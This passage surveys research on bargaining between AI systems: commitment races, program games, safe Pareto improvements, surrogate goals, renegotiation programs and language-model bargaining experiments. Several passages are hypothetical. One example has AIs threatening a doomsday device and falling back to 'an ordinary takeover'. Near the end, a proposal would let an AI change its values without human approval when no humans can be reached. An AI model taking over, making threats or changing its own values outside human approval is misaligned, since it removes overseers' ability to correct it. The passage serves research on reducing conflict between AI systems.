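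The post's author soon became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, the author estimated a 75% chance that the solution works, since an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to come under its influence. Three days later, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had made itself immovable without foreseeing the exception. This would avoid some fights, apparently without encouraging opponents to start them. But blind stubbornness would then be rewarded again, and the race may return. One commenter replied that refusing to yield punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, and so makes such decisions rarer. The author thought this might be right but was no longer confident, and now claimed only that the scheme would keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

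### Sound choices on mistaken beliefs

Mistaken beliefs can produce a clash even when neither agent is stubborn. In the game with demands of 0.4 and 0.6, a player should demand 0.6 if it thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to demand 0.4. If both players put that chance at 0.8, each expects 0.48 from demanding 0.6, so both demand it and get nothing. Both calculated correctly from their beliefs, but each needed a better forecast of the other's demand. That demand depended in turn on the other player's forecast of what the first would do.

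AIs might be able to avoid incompatible demands by reading each other's code. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who submits anything else meets defection.

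DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show that bargaining can still go wrong. They use a concept called subjective equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given its own beliefs about the other, and the beliefs may be wrong. In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for the people they represent, who meet only if both assistants pick the same slot:

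| | AI 2 picks slot 1 | AI 2 picks slot 2 | AI 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **AI 1 picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **AI 1 picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 might expect player 2 to submit a flexible program that picks slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1" and picks slot 2 otherwise. Such a program is sensible because it tries for player 2's favourite slot but yields to an opponent committed to slot 1. Player 1's best reply is "always slot 1", which would give it a payoff of 3. Player 2 may reason the same way and submit "always slot 2". Each program can read the other, but neither uses what it reads, so they pick different slots and the meeting never happens.

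Player 1 doesn't need to be very confident that player 2 will yield to choose the stubborn program, "always slot 1". Suppose it thinks player 2 will submit the flexible program with probability q and "always slot 2" otherwise. "Always slot 1" is then worth 3q on average, while the safe "always slot 2" is worth 1, so the stubborn program is better whenever q exceeds 1/3. A cleverer program might first check whether the opponent will yield, but the flexible program yields only to an opponent that doesn't check. Two flexible programs also clash, because each detects that the other isn't stubborn and picks its own preferred slot.

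DiGiovanni and colleagues stipulate these beliefs, so their example shows that AIs that read each other's code can miscoordinate, but not how often they would. The players in the example also submit their programs simultaneously, which rules out some obvious remedies.

### Three ways to avoid a clash

DiGiovanni drops that assumption in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026. The model has two phases. In the first, each AI can commit to constraints on how it will bargain, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends once each AI knows which program the other has committed to. In the second phase, the programs state their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. They either settle on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones, such as 50% and 70%, and carry out their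 fallback plans.

The AIs in this model can make partial commitments and refine them over time, for example by handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. Their commitments are fully credible, and neither has private information, such as how strong it is. Both assumptions should make agreement easier. DiGiovanni also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers, which could have the opposite effect.

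In a follow-up post, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks why AIs with these abilities wouldn't always make compatible demands, and examines three ways two such AIs, A and B, might try to do so.

B could look at A's program before choosing its own, perhaps on a server that both trust. But A can anticipate this and have its program demand more from anyone who looked. Looking suggests that B plans to adapt, and an agent that plans to adapt will probably accept a worse deal. If A's program demands 80% from an opponent that has looked, B gets 20% by looking. B does better to demand half without looking if it thinks that demand has more than a 40% chance of success. Instead of writing this rule in advance, A could watch the server and lock in a high demand once B has looked. The argument requires that A can find out whether B looked, or at least expects B to look.

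B could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand if the two sides' initial demands clash. This is the same escape clause, so A has the same reason to demand more. The next section covers renegotiation programs, which are designed to avoid this weakness.

The last possibility needs no information about the other's choice. If A and B make decisions in the same way, each could reason that choosing a fair demand makes the other likely to choose one too. DiGiovanni objects that two AIs can accept the same decision theory and still make decisions differently. They may model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. He also doesn't expect competition to make all capable AIs bargain alike, because how well a bargaining method works depends on the opponents it meets, and AIs with different histories will have met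 different opponents.

DiGiovanni claims only that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands. It seems false to him that miscoordination, or risking a costly conflict, is inevitable or rational. In the 2023 post he wrote that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He expected very aggressive demands to be unusual because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, but he doubted that anyone could be confident of this for AIs with values very different from ours.

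### Why not assume a Nash equilibrium?

DiGiovanni thinks it is unjustified to assume that rational players reach a Nash equilibrium in AI bargaining, though many economists would start there. The assumption would rule out the clash between the two stubborn scheduling programs. It is usually justified by supposing that each player somehow comes to know what the other will *actually* do, but the first of the three methods shows why an agent may prefer not to find out.

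DiGiovanni considers three defences of the assumption. The first is that capable AIs will have accurate beliefs because they can study each other's past behaviour, and some theorems show that players who learn this way can end up in equilibrium. He replies that past behaviour may not be enough to predict what an agent will do this time, because its earlier choices depended on beliefs it has since revised, and most of them were probably made with much less at stake. The second defence is that a rational agent can predict another by asking what it would do in the other's place. He finds it more plausible that there will be several clusters of similar agents, with accurate prediction only inside each cluster. He also quotes the economist David Pearce, who observed in 1984 that this kind of introspection presupposes a single rational choice. That presupposition is especially doubtful in the demand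 game, which has a line of equilibria.

The remaining defence is that real agents seem to play equilibria. DiGiovanni responds that people often don't, even in games far simpler than choosing among conditional commitments. He would rather ask which beliefs AIs are likely to hold about each other, and why. This approach is harder to turn into theorems and has not yet produced an estimate of how often capable AIs would clash.

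### What current language models demand

Experiments with language models provide a little evidence about such beliefs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a Nash demand game for 100 tokens. Like most games in the study, it ran for ten rounds, and players could see all earlier rounds. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, five times per pairing. Nine stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies.

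Among the models that played each other, average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the prize. Anthropic's models averaged between 32% and 41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Two players who both stay in Anthropic's range never clash, but they leave between 18 and 36 of the 100 tokens unclaimed. Affonso measured the size and spread of demands in this game, but not how often they clashed. That rate can't be calculated from the averages, because two players who each average 45 tokens will sometimes clash if both sometimes ask for 60.

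The models' cooperation rates in games like the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, and Affonso found that these rates did not predict how much the models demanded. This fits DiGiovanni's distinction between the two kinds of problem, although Anthropic's stronger models cooperated the most and demanded relatively little.

The models were also cautious in Chicken. Twenty of the 25 chose the risky option in fewer than 9% of rounds. Crashes stay rare as long as everyone behaves this way. But an opponent that expects others to yield more than 90% of the time does better by driving straight on, since in the 0.4/0.6 game it needs them to yield only two times in three.

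Players can also settle into a pattern over ten rounds with a visible history, which they couldn't do in a single high-stakes negotiation. A one-shot version would better test whether models from different developers have the same split in mind before they meet. It would still leave out most of what DiGiovanni describes, because the players could not bind themselves, read each other's programs or choose whether to look at the other's demand. Researchers could run a closer test by letting one model see the other's demand before making its own, telling the other model whether it had looked, and measuring whether demands rise when it has.

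Qian, Zhu, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with several leading language models and custom-built Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs statistically as they play. All played bargaining games with more than two players under the same conditions. The language models traded conservatively and earned about as much as the people. The Bayesian agents earned the most, by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. A player loses much less from a rejected proposal in a continuing negotiation than from a clash in the demand game, so the result may not carry over. But the caution of current models may not last if developers train AIs to earn as much as possible in markets like these.

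## Can the damage be limited without agreement on a fair split?

AIs that can't be sure of making compatible demands could still agree in advance to make a clash less destructive. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) do this without leaving any player worse off, whatever strategies the players started with.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts. A commission can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. Each commission does better with an army whatever the other side does, so both raise one, and if both then demand the desert, they go to war.

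The parliaments don't know what their commissions will demand, and they don't try to estimate the probabilities. They tell the commissions to raise no army, and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the commissions should make the same demands. A country that would have won the desert still wins it, but a harmless standoff replaces what would have been a war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one, since otherwise a country that kept its army could take the desert.

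The argument assumes that the commissions ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require agreement about who deserves the desert. An AI that uses the Nash bargaining solution and one that uses Kalai-Smorodinsky could both keep their standards. They would only need to agree on something better than war for cases where those standards clash. DiGiovanni adds in CLR's April 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an SPI that leaves demands unchanged makes neither side easier to exploit.

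### Simulated wars and surrogate goals

One way to limit the damage is to simulate a war instead of fighting it. Clifton considers two countries that dispute a territory neither can divide. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each country, a war would do 5 worth of damage to each side, and country 1 would win 60% of the time. The expected payoff from fighting is then 6 − 5 = 1 for country 1 and 4 − 5 = −1 for country 2. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can let a single run decide who gets the territory, which raises their expected payoffs to 6 and 4.

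However, the simulation changes how the countries bargain if they expect it to be used. Country 2 would rather surrender and get 0 than fight a real war and get −1, but it has no reason to surrender when a simulated war would give it 4. Country 1 might have gotten the whole territory through that surrender and now expects only 6, so it may refuse the scheme. In DiGiovanni's version, both sides therefore commit to bargain as if any war would be real, and to use the simulator only if bargaining fails.

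Surrogate goals, which Clifton credits to Tobias Baumann, deal with threats. The target of a threat hands its decisions to a successor that also cares about something the target doesn't value, such as the survival of a worthless object. The hope is that threateners will threaten the object instead. In Clifton's example, the payoffs are as follows, with the target's true payoff first:

| | Threaten true goal | Threaten surrogate goal | No threat |
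|---|---|---|---|
| **Target's side gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target's side refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

If the target's side refuses, the target loses 10 when the threat is against its true goal and nothing when the threat is against the surrogate goal. The successor still values the second outcome at −10, so it takes the threat seriously. After a refusal, the threatener does 0.1 better if it threatened the surrogate goal. If the target's side gives in half the time, the threatener's expected payoff is 1.55 from threatening the surrogate goal and 1.5 from threatening the true one. Switching to the surrogate goal also reduces the target's expected loss from 7.5 to 2.5.

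The margin is thin, though. If the successor gave in to surrogate threats only 49% of the time, the threatener would expect 1.48 and go back to threatening the true goal. The target could offset doubts about whether the successor will give in by making the surrogate goal easier to threaten. Clifton also points out that outsiders may find it hard to tell what an AI's goals are. A successor that really cares about the surrogate goal might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, and so on. Each new goal has to be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, so the target could end up giving away far more than it planned.

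### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues build SPIs for program games such as the Scheduling Game from the previous section. A renegotiation program contains a default, which is whatever program the player would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that names a replacement for bad outcomes. When it meets another program, it works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
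2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, it compares the replacement its own rule names with the one the other program's rule names.
4. If they are the same, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

In the Scheduling Game, players who follow "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" never meet. If both use programs that keep these defaults but name slot 3 as the replacement when they clash, the players meet there and each gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but if the demands clash, each AI attempts an ordinary takeover and neither uses the device.

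A player seems to lose nothing by adding such a rule to its default, as long as others don't treat it worse for doing so. If the players' rules name different replacements, the defaults apply as before. If they name the same one, neither player loses and at least one gains. But the players have to coordinate on a replacement. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of two parties that would both prefer a lottery to war. One accepts only a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning, and the other accepts only even odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem. They note that a player could accept whichever improvement the other side wants, which would often still be better than a clash.

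### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial solution that asks for less generosity. Each program announces a list of acceptable replacements, and the players take an efficient outcome from the overlap. How long a list is a selfish player willing to announce? The answer depends on the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), the payoff pair that gives each player the least it gets in any efficient outcome:

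PMM = (lowest u₁ in any efficient outcome, lowest u₂ in any efficient outcome).

Macé and colleagues explain the idea with a game called Costly War. Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide a territory worth 100 any way they like, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war and each gets −50. The efficient outcomes run from (100, 0) to (0, 100), so the PMM is (0, 0).

Suppose both countries have committed to demanding everything. Aliceland can list every outcome that gives Bobbesia 0 and itself anything from 0 to 100, and Bobbesia can do the reverse. The only outcome on both lists is (0, 0), which the countries could reach by tossing a coin between war and an even split. Their combined loss, compared with a peaceful deal, would then be 100 instead of the 200 they would lose by going to war.

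Aliceland's list offers Bobbesia only what it could have had by surrendering. The list also includes Aliceland's favourite outcome, (100, 0), in case Bobbesia will accept it. If Aliceland added (50, 50), Bobbesia could insist on half even if it might otherwise have accepted (100, 0). So if Aliceland is confident of getting its way, it will offer no more than the PMM. Bobbesia may be equally confident, in which case neither side offers more, so the guarantee can't be raised in general.

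Each player's list also has to depend on the other player's program. Suppose the lists would otherwise overlap only at (30, −10). If Aliceland always listed (0, 0), the players might select that outcome, and Aliceland would get 0 instead of 30. By reading Bobbesia's program, Aliceland can predict the (30, −10) outcome and add only outcomes that give it at least 30.

The theorem applies to any pair of programs where each is the best choice given its player's beliefs, but at least one player gets less than its PMM payoff. Given the same beliefs, each player expects to do at least as well with a version of its program that has the extra outcomes on its list. If both players use these versions, both are certain to get at least their PMM payoffs.

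The result needs several assumptions:

- The players know each other's payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly.
- They submit their programs independently.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one they would have chosen, the new choice leaves nobody worse off.
- Each player is certain that the other won't respond to renegotiation, or to a longer list, by bargaining harder.

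A player may also be indifferent between the two lists, so Macé and colleagues assume that players choose the longer one when it leaves them no worse off. They note that Matthew Rabin had derived the same guarantee for players who know each other's strategies, which the new theorem doesn't assume. They also note that Yudkowsky's procedure of listing ever-worse fallbacks, discussed in the previous section, guarantees players the PMM if they all use it. However, Yudkowsky didn't prove that each player would want to use it.

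The guarantee doesn't help in Nash's own game, because a player's worst efficient outcome gives it 0, the same as disagreement. Two AIs that both demand 0.6 can still end up with nothing. The guarantee helps only when breakdown is worse for a player than giving in completely. If disagreement gives each player −1, the guarantee raises the worst case to 0. In the earlier example of two AIs with different standards of fairness, every efficient deal gives player 1 at least 1/2, while player 2 can end up with 0. The PMM is therefore (1/2, 0), which is much better for both than the all-out war their commitments would have caused. Players can do better than the PMM if their lists overlap at higher payoffs, but the theorem doesn't ensure this.

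### Does a softer breakdown invite harder bargaining?

If players respond to a milder breakdown by demanding more, they can lose the entire benefit. In the 0.4/0.6 game, suppose an SPI raises the disagreement payoff from −1 to 0. If the players then move to the new random equilibrium, they make incompatible demands more often, and each player's expected payoff stays at 0.4. If they instead keep making demands as they would have at −1, it rises to about 0.416.

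Lukas Finnveden found a version of this problem in the argument for the PMM theorem. As DiGiovanni explains, a player with the longer list offers the fallback to any program that uses this kind of renegotiation, however hard that program bargains. The other player therefore has little to lose by accepting fewer outcomes. In Costly War, suppose Bobbesia can settle for 40 or hold out for 100. If the alternative is war, holding out is worthwhile only when Aliceland is more than 60% likely to give in, but if the alternative is a fallback worth 0, any chance above 40% is enough.

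The theorem assumes players are certain that offering the fallback won't make others bargain harder, so the flaw is in the argument for that assumption. DiGiovanni tentatively proposes making the fallback conditional, so that a program loses it if it bargains harder because of the offer. He thinks this looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed that it works formally. Even with this change, an AI might base its demands on a crude cue, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. An AI that doesn't use SPIs might then bargain harder against all those that do.

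DiGiovanni expects AIs to accept an SPI only from others whose demands don't rise because of it, but it is unclear how to judge whether the SPI raised a demand. One possible test is whether an AI demands the same as it would have if its counterpart had declined the SPI. Another is whether it demands the same as it would have if it had *known in advance* that its counterpart would decline. An AI that demands 60% from everyone passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a less damaging conflict.

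Either test requires others to verify what an AI would have done in a situation that never arose. This is easy in the theorem, which assumes that players can read each other's programs, but real AIs may be much harder to read. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might help, since others may only need to verify that a successor has the new goal and full control of the bargaining. The timing probably matters too, because an AI that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal chooses them knowing that threats won't hurt anything it currently cares about.

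### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that don't require anyone to inspect a player's reasoning. These SPIs use commitments that others can check by watching the players' actions, so a court could enforce them, or the players' concern for their reputations might be enough to make them comply.

In the main example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can send its navy or announce a claim. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, they go to war and each gets −10. Before acting, the countries play a "token game", in which each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. For each possible pair of papers, they have promised to carry out a particular lottery over the real actions.

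The lotteries turn every original payoff v into 0.6v + 2. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4 (the paper gives −5.5, which doesn't match its formula). Neither country does worse under any pair of choices. Because all the payoffs change by the same formula, the countries also have no new reason to be aggressive. In both games, sending the navy is the better choice only if the other side is more than 77% likely to make an announcement.

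The improvement is possible because the countries have options they would normally ignore, such as claiming the whole seaway, and some lotteries over these options are better for both countries than the usual outcomes. This method fails in Nash's game because every pair of demands that adds up to 1 is already efficient, and its payoffs must therefore stay as they are. That rules out any rescaling, so a clash must still give both players 0.

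Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and promise to act on that information. If all players can do this, an SPI exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after they discard every action that is worse than some other action whatever the others do. This result covers incompatible demands in Nash's game, but it again requires defaults to be verified.

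### What CLR plans to do

DiGiovanni expects capable AIs to use SPIs by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers will rule SPIs out by accident. An AI might make a crude early commitment that leaves no room for an SPI. As a precaution, developers might also forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

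CLR's April 2026 agenda includes tests of whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, overlook SPIs where they would clearly help, or make plain mistakes when reasoning about them. The tests would start with simple chats and move on to negotiations between AI agents. CLR wants to share clear failures with safety teams at AI companies and argue for keeping SPIs available when doing so sacrifices little. DiGiovanni warns that such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that results from today's models may not apply to later ones. CLR also wants to use AI for some of the theoretical work, although it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs.

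DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) gives more detail on how to run the tests and what should count as an unambiguous mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first tests, which looked at whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no figures. CLR was also building a benchmark of how well models understand SPIs. It said its very small capacity had limited its progress, and it scheduled a four-week course for August, partly to find people to hire.
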